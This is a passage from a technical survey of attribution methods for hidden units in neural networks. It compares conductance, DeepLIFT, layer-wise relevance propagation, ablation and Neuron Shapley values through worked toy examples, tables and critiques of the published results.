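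This leaves open which route to take. The second theorem excludes any single route that does not depend on the layers below, if partition consistency has to hold and the pixels have Integrated Gradients scores. One excluded route is the straight line from the baseline activations to the actual ones, which amounts to applying Integrated Gradients to the hidden layer as if it were the input.

The proof uses two pixels that both go from 0 to 1 and a network that computes their product. Integrated Gradients gives each pixel 1/2. Suppose the hidden units are h₁ = x₁² and h₂ = x₂, and the rest of the network computes √h₁ · h₂. Each unit depends on only one pixel, so each should also score 1/2. Integrating along a straight line in the hidden layer instead gives 1/3 to h₁ and 2/3 to h₂. (The paper's value for h₁ is 2/3 because its derivative is missing a factor of 1/2, but the contradiction remains.)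 Conductance follows the path the activations actually take, where h₁ is smaller than h₂ between the endpoints, and gives 1/2 to each.

A third theorem states that conductance satisfies all four axioms. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that uniqueness would require another axiom. The argument for conductance also depends on accepting Integrated Gradients for the pixels, because partition consistency only extends those scores to the hidden layer.

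The uniqueness claim for pixels is false as stated. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only ones that satisfy linearity, completeness, insensitivity to irrelevant inputs and "implementation invariance", which requires two networks computing the same function to get the same scores. They took the theorem from economics, where the function is the cost of a project and the scores are the participants' shares of it. The theorem assumes that the cost never falls when a participant demands more and that no share is negative. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that neural networks break both assumptions. The economic theorem covers only monotone paths, on which no input reverses direction, but when scores can be negative, non-monotone paths satisfy the same axioms. They repair the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no input have a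 negative score if the output never falls as inputs move from the baseline towards their actual values.

The repair doesn't carry over to conductance. As Lundstrom and colleagues mention, activations can rise and fall again while the image changes steadily, so the path in the hidden layer need not be monotone. Suppose the output is min(p, q), where units p and q both start at 0. As the image brightens, p rises to 1, then q rises to 1, and finally p drops back to 0.5. While p rises, q is still 0, so the output stays at 0. The rise in q lifts the output to 1 and the drop in p lowers it to 0.5, so q has a conductance of 1 and p has −0.5. The negative score correctly measures the effect of p's changes along the path, but it is misleading about p's role in the final image, because p is more active there than at the baseline, increasing p never lowers the output, and setting p to 0 would reduce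 the output from 0.5 to 0.

Dhamdhere and colleagues' theorem allows non-monotone paths, so this objection doesn't refute it. Lundstrom and colleagues leave the corresponding claim for continuous functions as a conjecture.

### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT gets by without the intermediate images. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje run the network once on the image and once on the baseline, which they call the reference, and record the difference Δ in every unit. Then they work backwards from the output with multipliers:

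multiplier = contribution / Δ

A multiplier is like a gradient, except that it is the slope over the whole interval from baseline to image instead of at one point. To combine multipliers across layers, one multiplies them along each path and adds the products, as in ordinary backpropagation.

In a convolutional or fully connected layer, the multiplier is the weight. The bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels out of the difference and gets no credit. For a ReLU, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input.

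In the small network, a + b goes from 0 to 4 while min(a + b, 1) goes from 0 to 1, so the multiplier across the cap is 1/4. The output weight is 3, so the multiplier from a or b to the output is 3/4. The contributions are 0.75 for a, 2.25 for b and −1 for c, the same as with conductance. The two methods needn't agree in a deeper network. Ancona and colleagues describe Rescale as a one-step approximation to Integrated Gradients that replaces the gradient at each nonlinearity with its average. Rescale is much faster. In 2018, Shrikumar and colleagues published a test on handwritten digits in which DeepLIFT took about 15 seconds and Neuron Integrated Gradients took 564 seconds with only 10 steps.

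The other DeepLIFT rule, RevealCancel, separates the positive and negative inputs to a ReLU and averages the effect of each over the two orders of adding them. For example, a network can compute the smaller of two units' activations, 3 and 1, as 3 − ReLU(3 − 1) = 1. Rescale gives all the credit to the smaller unit. Under RevealCancel, adding +3 first raises the ReLU's output by 3, and adding it second raises it by 2, for an average of 2.5. Adding −1 first changes nothing, and adding it second lowers the output by 1, for an average of −0.5. The network subtracts the ReLU's output from the larger unit's activation, so the larger unit scores 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and the smaller one scores 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5.

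The scores in each answer add up to 1. Integrated Gradients gives the same result as Rescale here, while Shapley values, which average over all orders of adding units, split the credit evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. The smaller unit should get all the credit if the question is which unit limited the output, but an even split makes more sense if the question is which units the output needed.

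However, Shrikumar and colleagues observe that RevealCancel can give credit to inputs that are too weak to push a ReLU past its threshold and may be noise. In their experiments on DNA sequences, they got cleaner scores by using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards, but it needs no run on a baseline. It starts with the whole output as the relevance of the output unit and passes it down. A unit k with relevance Rₖ gives each unit i in the layer below

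Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

where a stands for an activation and w for a weight. A unit that supplies a third of the sum entering k receives a third of k's relevance. If the unit works against the sum, it receives relevance of the opposite sign. Concept Relevance Propagation, a later extension, restricts the backward pass to chosen units in order to find out what they respond to.

Bach and colleagues first present this formula without biases. Ancona and colleagues analyse a version called ε-LRP, which adds the bias to the sum in the denominator, along with a tiny number ε to avoid division by zero. The bias then receives a share of the relevance like any other input, but that share is not passed back to earlier layers.

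To apply it to the small network, let u = a + b and write the cap as min(u, 1) = ReLU(u) − ReLU(u − 1), which holds for u ≥ 0. With u = 4, the two ReLUs equal 4 and 3, and their output weights of 3 and −3 give them relevances of 12 and −9. Unit c has a relevance of −1. The first ReLU passes 3 to a and 9 to b. The second has inputs of 1 from a and 3 from b and a bias of −1, so it passes −3 to a, −9 to b and +3 to the bias. The totals are 0 for a, 0 for b, −1 for c and 3 for the bias.

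These scores are the same as those from gradient times activation. Ancona and colleagues prove that the two methods agree whenever ReLUs are the only nonlinearities, because a ReLU's output divided by its input equals its gradient, which is 1 when the ReLU is active and 0 when it isn't. So this form of LRP has the same problem with saturation, although Sundararajan and colleagues count LRP among the methods that avoid it. With sigmoid units, ε-LRP differs from gradient times activation, but Ancona and colleagues found that its scores were not meaningful, probably because the ratio of output to input becomes very large when the input is near zero.

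Leaving the biases out of the denominator restores completeness but can give a positive score to an input that lowers the output. With the cap written as above, the scores become 0.75, 2.25 and −1. If one writes the same cap as 1 − ReLU(1 − u), the ReLU is 0 on this image and the output consists of a bias of 3 and a contribution of −1 from c. With the bias left out, c is the only input with a share, so it receives the entire relevance of +2.

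| Method | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 0.75 | 2.25 | −1 | 2 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 0.75 | 2.25 | −1 | 2 |
| LRP with biases (which absorb 3) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| LRP without biases, cap as ReLU(u) − ReLU(u − 1) | 0.75 | 2.25 | −1 | 2 |
| LRP without biases, cap as 1 − ReLU(1 − u) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Whether LRP is complete therefore depends on the rule. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods whose scores add up, calls LRP complete by construction, and the basic rule it gives has no bias term. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) makes a narrower claim. It lists several modified rules and says that only two of them guarantee conservation from layer to layer. These are the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to positive evidence, and the αβ-rule, which weights positive and negative evidence separately and conserves relevance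 only if α and β add up to 1. The paper's main criticism is that users have to tune the settings, or mix the rules, for each dataset.

According to the taxonomy, some LRP rules can give relevance to an input that has no effect. The rule without biases also does this to hidden units. Suppose the output is ReLU(d + 1) − d − 1 + e, where d and e are hidden units with activations of 1. Because d is never negative, the first three terms always cancel and the output equals e, but the rule still gives d and e a relevance of 0.5 each.

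### The same function with different scores

DeepLIFT has a related problem, which Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate with two small networks:

- f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two compute the same function. If x₁ is at least 1, the expressions inside the outer ReLU are equal, and if x₁ is below 1, both outputs are 0. For an input of x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both outputs are 1.

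Both networks also contain the same hidden unit, ReLU(x₂), with an activation of 1. With a baseline of zero and the Rescale rule, its score is −0.5 in f and −1 in g. In f, the value entering the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 while the ReLU's output goes from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/2 and halves the contributions of both hidden units. In g, the threshold of 1 applies only to x₁, so the value entering the outer ReLU goes from 0 to 1, the multiplier is 1, and the contribution of ReLU(x₂) stays at −1. In both networks, the scores correctly add up to the change in output, which is 1 (1.5 − 0.5 in f and 2 − 1 in g).

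Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the chain rule failing for slopes over finite intervals. The rule does hold in a chain with one unit per layer, because the intermediate differences cancel. It fails when several units feed the same ReLU, because one average slope is then applied to all of them, even though the ReLU may have been inactive for part of the path. Conductance integrates along the whole path and gives ReLU(x₂) a score of −0.5 in both networks. In general, conductance depends on the later layers only through the function they compute.

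This matters because training could arrive at either network, depending on the random starting weights. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the objection against both DeepLIFT and LRP, but it applies to LRP only under some of its rules. LRP gives the same two splits as DeepLIFT if the rule leaves out biases. If the rule includes them, LRP equals gradient times activation in a ReLU network and gives ReLU(x₂) a score of −1 in both cases. This form of LRP avoids the objection but does not satisfy completeness.

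### Changing the baseline

Conductance and DeepLIFT explain the difference between an output and its baseline value, so changing the baseline changes the difference being explained. The following table varies the baseline for one image, with a = 1, b = 3, c = 2 and an output of 2. It assumes that the activations move steadily from their baseline values, in which case the two methods give identical scores.

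| Baseline | Output at baseline | Change to explain | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three units at 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.75 | 2.25 | −1 |
| The same picture at half brightness | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A picture with only c active, at 4 | −2 | 4 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1 |

At half brightness, a + b is already 2, above the cap, so a and b get scores of zero. In the last row, c has a positive score although it lowers the output, because it is less active on the image than at the baseline. LRP doesn't use a baseline, so its scores are the same in every row.

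With a black baseline, attribution scores can miss units that detect dark things. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a blackbird. A black pixel is the same in the image and the baseline, so Integrated Gradients gives it a score of 0 however much the network relies on it. A hidden unit whose patch of the image is entirely black also has a conductance of 0, because its activation doesn't change along the path.

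One remedy is to average the scores over several baselines, such as a black and a white image or a sample of training images. The scores then add up to the output minus the average baseline output. But averaging can hide an effect, as in the first and last rows of the table, where c averages 0.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores divide up the output. They add that this isn't enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until the network's output for "elephant" is zero. With that photograph as the baseline, the scores would partly reflect the microscope. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking what one wants to measure differences against. They use the black background for handwritten digits, and either the typical frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence for DNA.

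They also prefer logits to probabilities, because a probability limits the total that units can contribute. If the probability starts at 0.5, the contributions of the units that raise it can add up to at most 0.5, however much those units raise the logit.

### Is a share what the unit did?

Dhamdhere and colleagues imagine using conductance to produce explanations such as "about 20%" of a prediction being due to glare. Completeness guarantees that the shares add up to the output, but this alone doesn't show that each share is what its unit did, which is needed for such an explanation.

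Dividing an output among units requires a definite total. Choosing a baseline and a quantity of interest fixes that total, but different choices give 2, −0.5 or 4 for the same image in the table above. Percentages are also awkward when some shares are negative. In the first row, b accounts for 112.5% of the change.

The shares must then add up to that total. Exact conductance has been proven to meet this requirement, and DeepLIFT is designed to meet it, though Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT fails when a network multiplies units together. In the small network, LRP with biases assigned 3 points to a bias rather than to the units.

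Conductance is not the only reasonable way to divide the output. For the small network, Shapley values give 1.5, 1.5 and −1, which also sum to 2. Conductance assigns more to b than to a because b grew three times as fast while the signal was below the cap. Shapley values are equal for a and b because either could fill the cap alone. Both methods satisfy linearity and insensitivity, so these properties give no reason to prefer one over the other.

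Even if conductance is the right way to divide the output, the scores for units a and b may be weak evidence of how the network processes the photograph. Both units get their entire scores from the first quarter of the path, where the images are much darker than the photograph. The training data may not have included such dark images, and the network may process them differently.

Finally, a unit's share would have to match the effect of removing that unit. Removing b alone leaves the output at 2, even though b's share is 2.25. Shrikumar and colleagues (2018) note that the contributions of all the units in a layer add up to the effect of returning the whole layer to its baseline values, but the contributions of only some of the units need not add up to the effect of returning just those units to baseline.

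## Removing units: ablation and Neuron Shapley values

Removing units from the small network has so far served only to check other scores. Such an experiment is an ablation, and its result can serve as a score in its own right. One fixes a unit's activation at some value r, whatever the image, and compares the two outputs:

ablation effect of unit j = F(h) − F(h with hⱼ = r)

The effect is positive if the output is lower without the unit. For a channel, one usually fixes the whole feature map.

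Ablation is an intervention in which one changes the network and observes what happens, whereas gradients and contributions describe the network running as usual. It needs no gradients or rule for dividing credit, and it can be used with any measurable quantity, including accuracy over thousands of images. It also passes the rescaling test if the replacement value r is zero or the unit's own mean, because rescaling a unit multiplies its mean by the same factor.

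In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) stress that they fix activations and leave the weights unchanged. Setting a filter's weights to zero is not quite the same, because the bias remains and the channel outputs a constant that may not be zero.

### Choosing the replacement value

With 0 as the replacement value, unit c in the small network has an effect of −1. If c averages 3 over some set of images and is fixed at that mean instead, the output falls from 2 to 1.5, so the effect is +0.5 and c now seems to support the class. Both results are correct, because the first measures the effect relative to c being inactive and the second relative to its average activation.

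Zero is an obvious choice for a ReLU unit, since an inactive ReLU outputs zero. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, prefer a filter's mean output over a set of validation images. They reason that this stops the filter from passing on any information about the image but preserves the average signal that the next layer receives, which zeros would not. (They still call the operation "zeroing out", so a reader can easily mistake which value they used.)

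Morcos and colleagues compared the two values on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They fixed more and more channels at either zero or the mean, calculated separately for each position in the feature map. Using the mean did significantly more damage, so they used zero in all their other experiments. A possible reason is that many ReLU units output zero most of the time. A unit that outputs 10 on one image in ten and 0 on the rest has a mean of 1, a value it never takes. Fixing it at 1 sends later layers a weak signal that its pattern is present in every image, and these signals add up when hundreds of channels are fixed this way.

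One can also set the unit to its activation on the baseline image, which may not be zero. Ablation then uses the same reference as conductance and DeepLIFT, so the scores are easier to compare.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose replacing a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. They argue that a replacement can delete information that later layers need, or "spoof" those layers by inserting false information, so that they treat the input as a different one or end up in a state that never occurred in training. In their view, only the damage from deletion reflects the component's importance. They therefore use gradient descent, starting from the mean, to search for the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones on average. No other replacement that ignores the input can do better,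 because the expected damage from a random replacement is an average over constants, which can't be lower than the damage from the best constant.

They tested this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences that the model has to complete with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the mean and 17.7% as much as a value taken from another random input. If their argument is right, most of the damage that the usual ablations measured in this model came from spoofing. Zero did more damage than the mean, the reverse of what Morcos and colleagues found. The components were attention heads and larger blocks, for which zero isn't a natural resting value as it is for ReLU units, so the percentages may not carry over to CNN channels.

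Optimal ablation makes sense only over a set of inputs, because on a single image the best constant is the unit's own activation and the damage is always zero.

### Activations the network never meets

Spoofing is one example of a more general problem, which is that ablation can put a network into states that no image produces. Suppose units d and e have the same activation on every image, and a later unit computes ReLU(d − e) and feeds the "lorry" logit. On real images, the later unit is always 0. Setting e to zero makes the later unit equal to d, which raises the "lorry" logit. Ablation therefore shows that e has an effect on "lorry", but only through a unit that never affects the output on a real image.

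Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such a route a hidden pathway. They also show that unnatural states are hard to avoid when units are changed individually. Suppose the joint activations of two units always lie within a circle of radius r. Combining the first unit's value from one image with the second unit's value from another can produce a point up to 1.41r from the centre, outside the circle. The same problem arises for every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes, where the range of each unit does not depend on the values of the others. Replacing a unit's value with a fixed one carries the same risk.

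If the later layers don't react to an unnatural state, it is harmless for most claims about the output. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on what one wants to claim. They also construct a case in which a change seems harmless in one context but flips the predicted class in another, so a single test set can't rule out the problem.

It is unclear how often interventions succeed through hidden pathways in practice, and the measurements so far come from language models. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) planted hidden pathways in pretrained models and built a test to detect interventions that use them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on unusual activity in later units. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for one method on one task. Liu also found that interventions tuned by optimisation tend to end up using hidden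 pathways. This may be a problem for optimal ablation, which tunes its constant, although the aim of that tuning is to preserve the model's behaviour rather than to produce a new answer.

Retraining the network after each removal would let the later layers adapt to the new activations, but the score would then measure what a different network can do without the unit rather than what the unit did in the original. Ghorbani and Zou don't retrain, mainly because it would take too much computation.

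### Redundancy and interaction

In the small network, removing a or b alone changes nothing, removing both lowers the output by 3, and removing c raises it by 1. Single ablations therefore give a, b and c scores of 0, 0 and −1, the same as gradient times activation, and miss the joint effect of a and b, which is the largest in the network.

The interaction between two units is the effect of removing both minus the effects of removing each alone. For a and b it is 3 − 0 − 0 = 3. It can also be negative, as when the output is min(p, q) and both units are 1. Removing either unit or both then lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Single ablations therefore underrate units like a and b, which can replace each other, and overrate units like p and q, which work only together.

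Removing units cumulatively can reveal redundancy. Morcos and colleagues removed channels in random order and plotted the network's accuracy. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels. There was a smaller difference among 200 networks with the same architecture and correct labels, where the five that did best on new images withstood removals better than the five that did worst. These curves describe the network as a whole and don't give each unit a score.

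### The Shapley formula

The Shapley value does give each unit a score. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Ghorbani and Zou treat the filters of a CNN as the players. Let V(S) be the network's performance when only the units in the set S work normally and all others sit at their replacement values. With n units, the value of unit i is

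φᵢ = (1/n) · Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S of the other units, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of those sets that are the same size as S. The formula therefore averages the effect of adding unit i over all sets of each size, then over the sizes.

In the small network, with the output as V and zero as the replacement, adding a when no other unit is present raises the output by 3. When one other unit is present, adding a raises the output by 0 if that unit is b and by 3 if it is c, an average of 1.5. When both are present, adding a changes nothing. The Shapley value of a is the average of 3, 1.5 and 0, which is 1.5. The same calculation gives 1.5 for b. Adding c always lowers the output by 1, so its Shapley value is −1.

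| Score | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing each unit alone | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Conductance | 0.75 | 2.25 | −1 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 2 |

The bottom two rows divide the same total differently because Shapley values depend only on the outputs with each unit on or off, while conductance depends on the whole path from off to on. If b were 30 instead of 3, it would fill the cap almost by itself at the start of the path. Conductance would be about 0.1 for a and 2.9 for b, but their Shapley values would still be 1.5 each.

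Ghorbani and Zou justify the Shapley formula as the only one that satisfies four axioms. Three are familiar from conductance: completeness, a score of 0 for units that never matter, and additivity, which is linearity for plain sums. The new one is symmetry, which requires two units to have the same score if they are interchangeable in every subnetwork. To show how additivity could be useful, they give the example of hospitals that can't share patient data. Each hospital could score the filters on its own data, and the scores could then be added up to get the overall ones.

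The proof uses the fact that every metric is a weighted sum of simple metrics, each of which is 1 if all the units in some group are present and 0 otherwise. In a simple metric, units outside the group must score 0, and the members must share the 1 equally because they are interchangeable. Additivity then fixes the scores for every other metric. For the small network, the sum is 3 if a is present, plus 3 if b is present, minus 3 if both are, minus 1 if c is. Unit a gets its own 3 and half of the −3, so its score is 1.5.

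The scores add up to V with all units minus V with none. Ghorbani and Zou give the total as V with all units, which is nearly true on ImageNet, where a network with no working filters classifies about one in a thousand images correctly. It isn't true for a classifier with two classes, which is right about half the time even if it gives the same answer for every image.

The uniqueness result holds only for a given V, and V depends on the replacement value. Suppose a and b have means of 0.5 and 2, and we use these means as the replacement values. The cap is then reached whether the units are intact or replaced, so both have a Shapley value of 0. These values also satisfy the axioms.

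A unit's Shapley value also doesn't predict the effect of removing only that unit. Two independent units that each add 1.5 to the output have the same Shapley values as a and b, but removing one of them lowers the output by 1.5, while removing only a doesn't change it. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) warns that individual contributions don't reveal redundancy. Finding it requires analysing the units in pairs as well.

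Neuron Shapley values are usually computed for all layers together, whereas conductance is computed for each layer separately. Suppose an early unit feeds a later one, which alone produces an output of 1. Conductance gives each unit a score of 1, since each carries the whole output in its own layer, while Shapley values give each 0.5, because removing either one eliminates the output.

### Estimating the values by sampling

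Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, has 17,216 filters before its output layer, so the formula requires evaluating 2 to the power of 17,216 subnetworks. Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values with three shortcuts.

A unit's Shapley value is its average effect over all the orders in which one could add the units, so a random sample of orders gives an unbiased estimate. The Neuron Shapley algorithm starts with the full network, removes the filters one at a time in a random order, and records the change in performance at each removal. It repeats this for many orders and averages the changes for each filter.

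Within each order, the algorithm stops evaluating once performance falls below a floor, and it counts all the remaining changes as zero. Removing about 10% of the filters at random is enough to break Inception-v3, so this early truncation makes more than 90% of the evaluations unnecessary.

The last shortcut, bandit selection, aims to identify the top 100 filters rather than measure every filter precisely. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each filter's value and continues to sample only the filters whose interval still contains the current hundredth-highest value. On SqueezeNet, a smaller CNN, it needed 8.7% as many samples as plain sampling, and the values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988.

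Truncation changes what the scores mean. The full Shapley value averages over subnetworks of every size, but in Inception-v3 nearly all of these are too damaged to classify anything, and truncation gives filters no credit in them. The estimated values therefore reflect how much a filter matters in a network that has lost between none and about a tenth of its other filters. "Every possible subset" doesn't accurately describe these estimates, though they may well be more useful than the full average.

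The Neuron Shapley run on Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Conductance took 19 hours, and Ghorbani and Zou conclude that the two methods need nearly the same amount of computation. But they computed conductance separately for each filter. With the simplified formula that Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje published in 2018, one backward pass gives the gradients for all filters. At Ghorbani and Zou's settings of 100 images and 50 steps per image, conductance would then need about 5,000 passes, compared with the tens of millions they report for either method.

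### A few filters that Inception-v3 can't do without

Ghorbani and Zou used half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to score the filters of Inception-v3 and tested the removals on the other half. Removing the 10 filters with the highest scores cut accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 8%, and removing the top 30 cut it to chance level. Removing 20 random filters didn't change accuracy.

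Removing fewer than 0.2% of the filters is therefore enough to disable the network. A network reduced to those 30 filters would be useless too, so this result doesn't show that they perform most of the computation. The top 100 filters tend to be in the early layers, whose outputs feed all the later ones. Fixing an early filter at its mean disturbs thousands of later activations, so some of the damage may come from false signals rather than lost information, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

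In a second experiment, Ghorbani and Zou looked for filters that matter to one class. They set aside the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy and scored the rest by recall on a single class, such as zebra or dumbbell. Removing the top 40 sharply reduced recall for that class but left overall accuracy intact. For all four classes shown, this reduced class recall more than removing filters chosen by weight size, response size or the effect of removing each filter alone. However, each class had only 25 images for scoring and 25 for testing, so a single image changes recall by 4 percentage points.

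Training affects how concentrated importance is in a few units. Dropout switches off random units during training, which encourages redundancy. Ghorbani and Zou trained one SqueezeNet with dropout and one without. The one with dropout withstood the loss of high-value filters better, though removing the top 30 still ruined its performance. Dixit and colleagues scored a layer of 200 neurons in small networks that classify handwritten digits. In networks trained with a penalty on large weights, removing the top 40 neurons reduced accuracy to chance. Without the penalty, accuracy fell only to about 50%, because the work was spread over more neurons.

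### Neuron Shapley against conductance

Ghorbani and Zou compared their method with conductance on several tasks.

| Test | Neuron Shapley | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters to remove before Inception-v3 is guessing | 30 | About twice as many |
| Accuracy on "carousel" without the top 10 filters | 20% | 64% |
| Accuracy on "carousel" without the top 20 filters | 8% | 40% |
| Face classifier after repair, average accuracy | 91.7% | 88.7% |
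| Filters to remove to defeat an attack | 16 | 20 |
| Accuracy on normal images after that removal | 67% | 53.2% |

Neuron Shapley performs best in every row, but the tests favour it. Each test fixes filters at their means and measures the change in performance, and Shapley values are averages of such changes. Conductance instead divides up a class score on individual images, starting from a black baseline. The results show that Neuron Shapley is the better method for choosing which filters to remove, but not that it more accurately explains how the network reached a particular output. Using ablation to judge other scores also raises separate problems.

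### Repairing a classifier by deleting filters

Removing a filter with a negative value tends to improve performance. Ghorbani and Zou used this to repair a 2,976-filter SqueezeNet that classified faces as male or female. The network was trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and was right on 98.0% of CelebA test images. On a test set balanced by gender and skin colour, its accuracy averaged 84.9%, and it was only 54.7% on the faces of black women.

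The Shapley repair scored each filter by its contribution to accuracy on half of the balanced set and removed the filters with the most negative values. On the other half, average accuracy rose to 91.7%, and accuracy on black women's faces rose to 81.9%. Accuracy on the celebrity photographs fell only slightly. The Shapley repair removed far fewer filters than the repair based on conductance, which removed 105 to reach 88.7%.

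This is a large improvement for a change that involves no retraining. But it required labelled photographs from a balanced set, and someone who has those could also use them to retrain a small part of the network. Such retraining would be a more demanding comparison than conductance.

The other repair concerned adversarial attacks, in which someone changes an image imperceptibly to make the network misclassify it. A filter scored highly if it helped the attack succeed and did little for accuracy on normal images. Removing the 16 highest-scoring filters from Inception-v3 cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, and accuracy on normal images fell from 74% to 67%. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that this does not defend against an attacker who knows which filters are gone and designs a new attack. The success rate of attacks designed on other networks fell by 37% on average.

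More recent work repairs weights instead of deleting whole filters. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) deals with backdoors, hidden triggers that make a network give an attacker's chosen answer. The method compares each neuron's Shapley-based score in the backdoored network with its score in a clean counterpart. It then traces the neurons whose scores changed most back to particular weights in the filters. The comparison requires a clean network, which the owner of a compromised one may not have.

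### What the removed filters detected

The filters removed from the face classifier had negative values, meaning that accuracy on the balanced set tended to rise when each one was fixed at its mean. Many kinds of filter could have that effect, so the repair doesn't show that these filters detected skin colour or some stereotype about women's faces.

Suppose a filter responds to dim lighting and pushes the score towards "male". It is more active than average in dim photographs, so fixing it at its mean removes the extra push, and some women's faces near the boundary move to the correct side. If the network responds to photographs of black women as if they were dim, accuracy on those photographs rises most. Classifications of the celebrity photographs hardly change, because most of them are far from the boundary. The repair works even though the filter detects neither gender nor anything specific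 to faces. In the experiment, accuracy on white women's faces also improved substantially, which would fit a general shift away from "male" at least as well as the removal of something tied to skin colour.

The network might also get more faces right after the removal because the new activations switch on a hidden pathway that it never used before. The improvement would then be real, but we would learn little from it about how the original network made its mistakes.

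The effect of removing a filter also depends on what the remaining filters can produce. Dixit and colleagues applied Shapley analysis to a network that generates faces, where the effect of a removal is visible in the image, whereas in a classifier only the score changes. Removing a group of filters that contributed to brown hair made the faces blond, and removing a group for blond hair made them brunette. Without the filters for teeth, smiling faces closed their lips. When the filters for eyes were also removed, dark patches appeared around the eyes, presumably because the remaining filters could not produce a plausible substitute. Dixit and colleagues say that their method shows what each unit contributes but not how. Finding out what a filter detects requires examining the images and patterns that activate it.

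### Larger models and continual learning

Researchers have extended the method to other kinds of network. *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (2025) scores neurons layer by layer in networks that learn a separate function for each connection. Dixit and colleagues scored the 256 "experts", or specialised sub-networks, of the language model Mixtral 8x7B, using zero as the replacement. On school mathematics problems, removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-scoring one. The analysis took almost nine days on one graphics processor, even though it sampled only 1,000 orders and treated each expert as one unit.

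Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, use the scores to choose which filters to protect. In continual learning, a network learns one task after another, and training on new classes usually overwrites what it learned about the old ones. After each task, they score the filters with Ghorbani and Zou's sampling method, freeze the most valuable ones and train the rest on the next task. Later tasks can still use the frozen filters, and results were much worse without that access.

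With ImageNet split into 10 tasks, Vahedifar and colleagues report an average accuracy of 41.3%, against 38.4% for the next best method that stores no old images. But the final accuracies they list for the ten tasks average 39.4%, the same figure they give in their comparison of computing requirements, which would reduce the lead from about 3 points to 1. They also claim almost no forgetting, yet accuracy on the first task fell from 78.0% to 21.2% by the end, and the first nine tasks lost about 32 points on average. Freezing filters can't prevent this on its own, presumably because the new classes compete with the old ones in a shared output layer. When the network receives the task along with the image and chooses only among that task's classes, the paper reports no forgetting and a clearer lead, 57.8% against 51.4%.

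Vahedifar and colleagues credit the Shapley scores for their method's lead over Winning SubNetwork, an older method that also freezes part of the network after each task. The lead was almost 16 points on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. But their method selects whole filters, while Winning SubNetwork selects individual weights, so the scores are not the only difference. A direct test would keep their freezing procedure and replace the Shapley values with a score that takes less compute, such as gradient times activation.

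## Testing whether a score is right

The table below lists all the scores for the small network and the question each one is used to answer. Methods that need a baseline or replacement value use zero for all three units.

| Score | a | b | c | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 3 | 2 | How active is the unit on this image? |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | How fast would the output change if the unit changed slightly? |
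| Influence along the path | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.5 | How fast would it change, averaged from baseline to image? |
| Gradient × activation | 0 | 0 | −1 | How far would the output fall without the unit, if it kept its present slope? |
| Removing each unit alone | 0 | 0 | −1 | How far does the output fall without the unit? |
| Conductance | 0.75 | 2.25 | −1 | How much of the output's change passed through the unit? |
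| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 0.75 | 2.25 | −1 | The same, with one average slope for each nonlinearity |
| LRP with biases | 0 | 0 | −1 | What share of the output reaches the unit when each layer passes it back in proportion to its inputs? |
| LRP without biases, cap as two ReLUs | 0.75 | 2.25 | −1 | The same, with no share for the biases |
| LRP without biases, cap as one ReLU | 0 | 0 | 2 | The same, for another way of writing the network |
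| Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 | How much does adding the unit change the output, averaged over all sets of the others? |

Most of the scores indicate that c lowers the output. The scores for a and b are both zero in some rows, equal but nonzero in others, and in a ratio of 1 to 3 in the rest.

### What a score can get wrong

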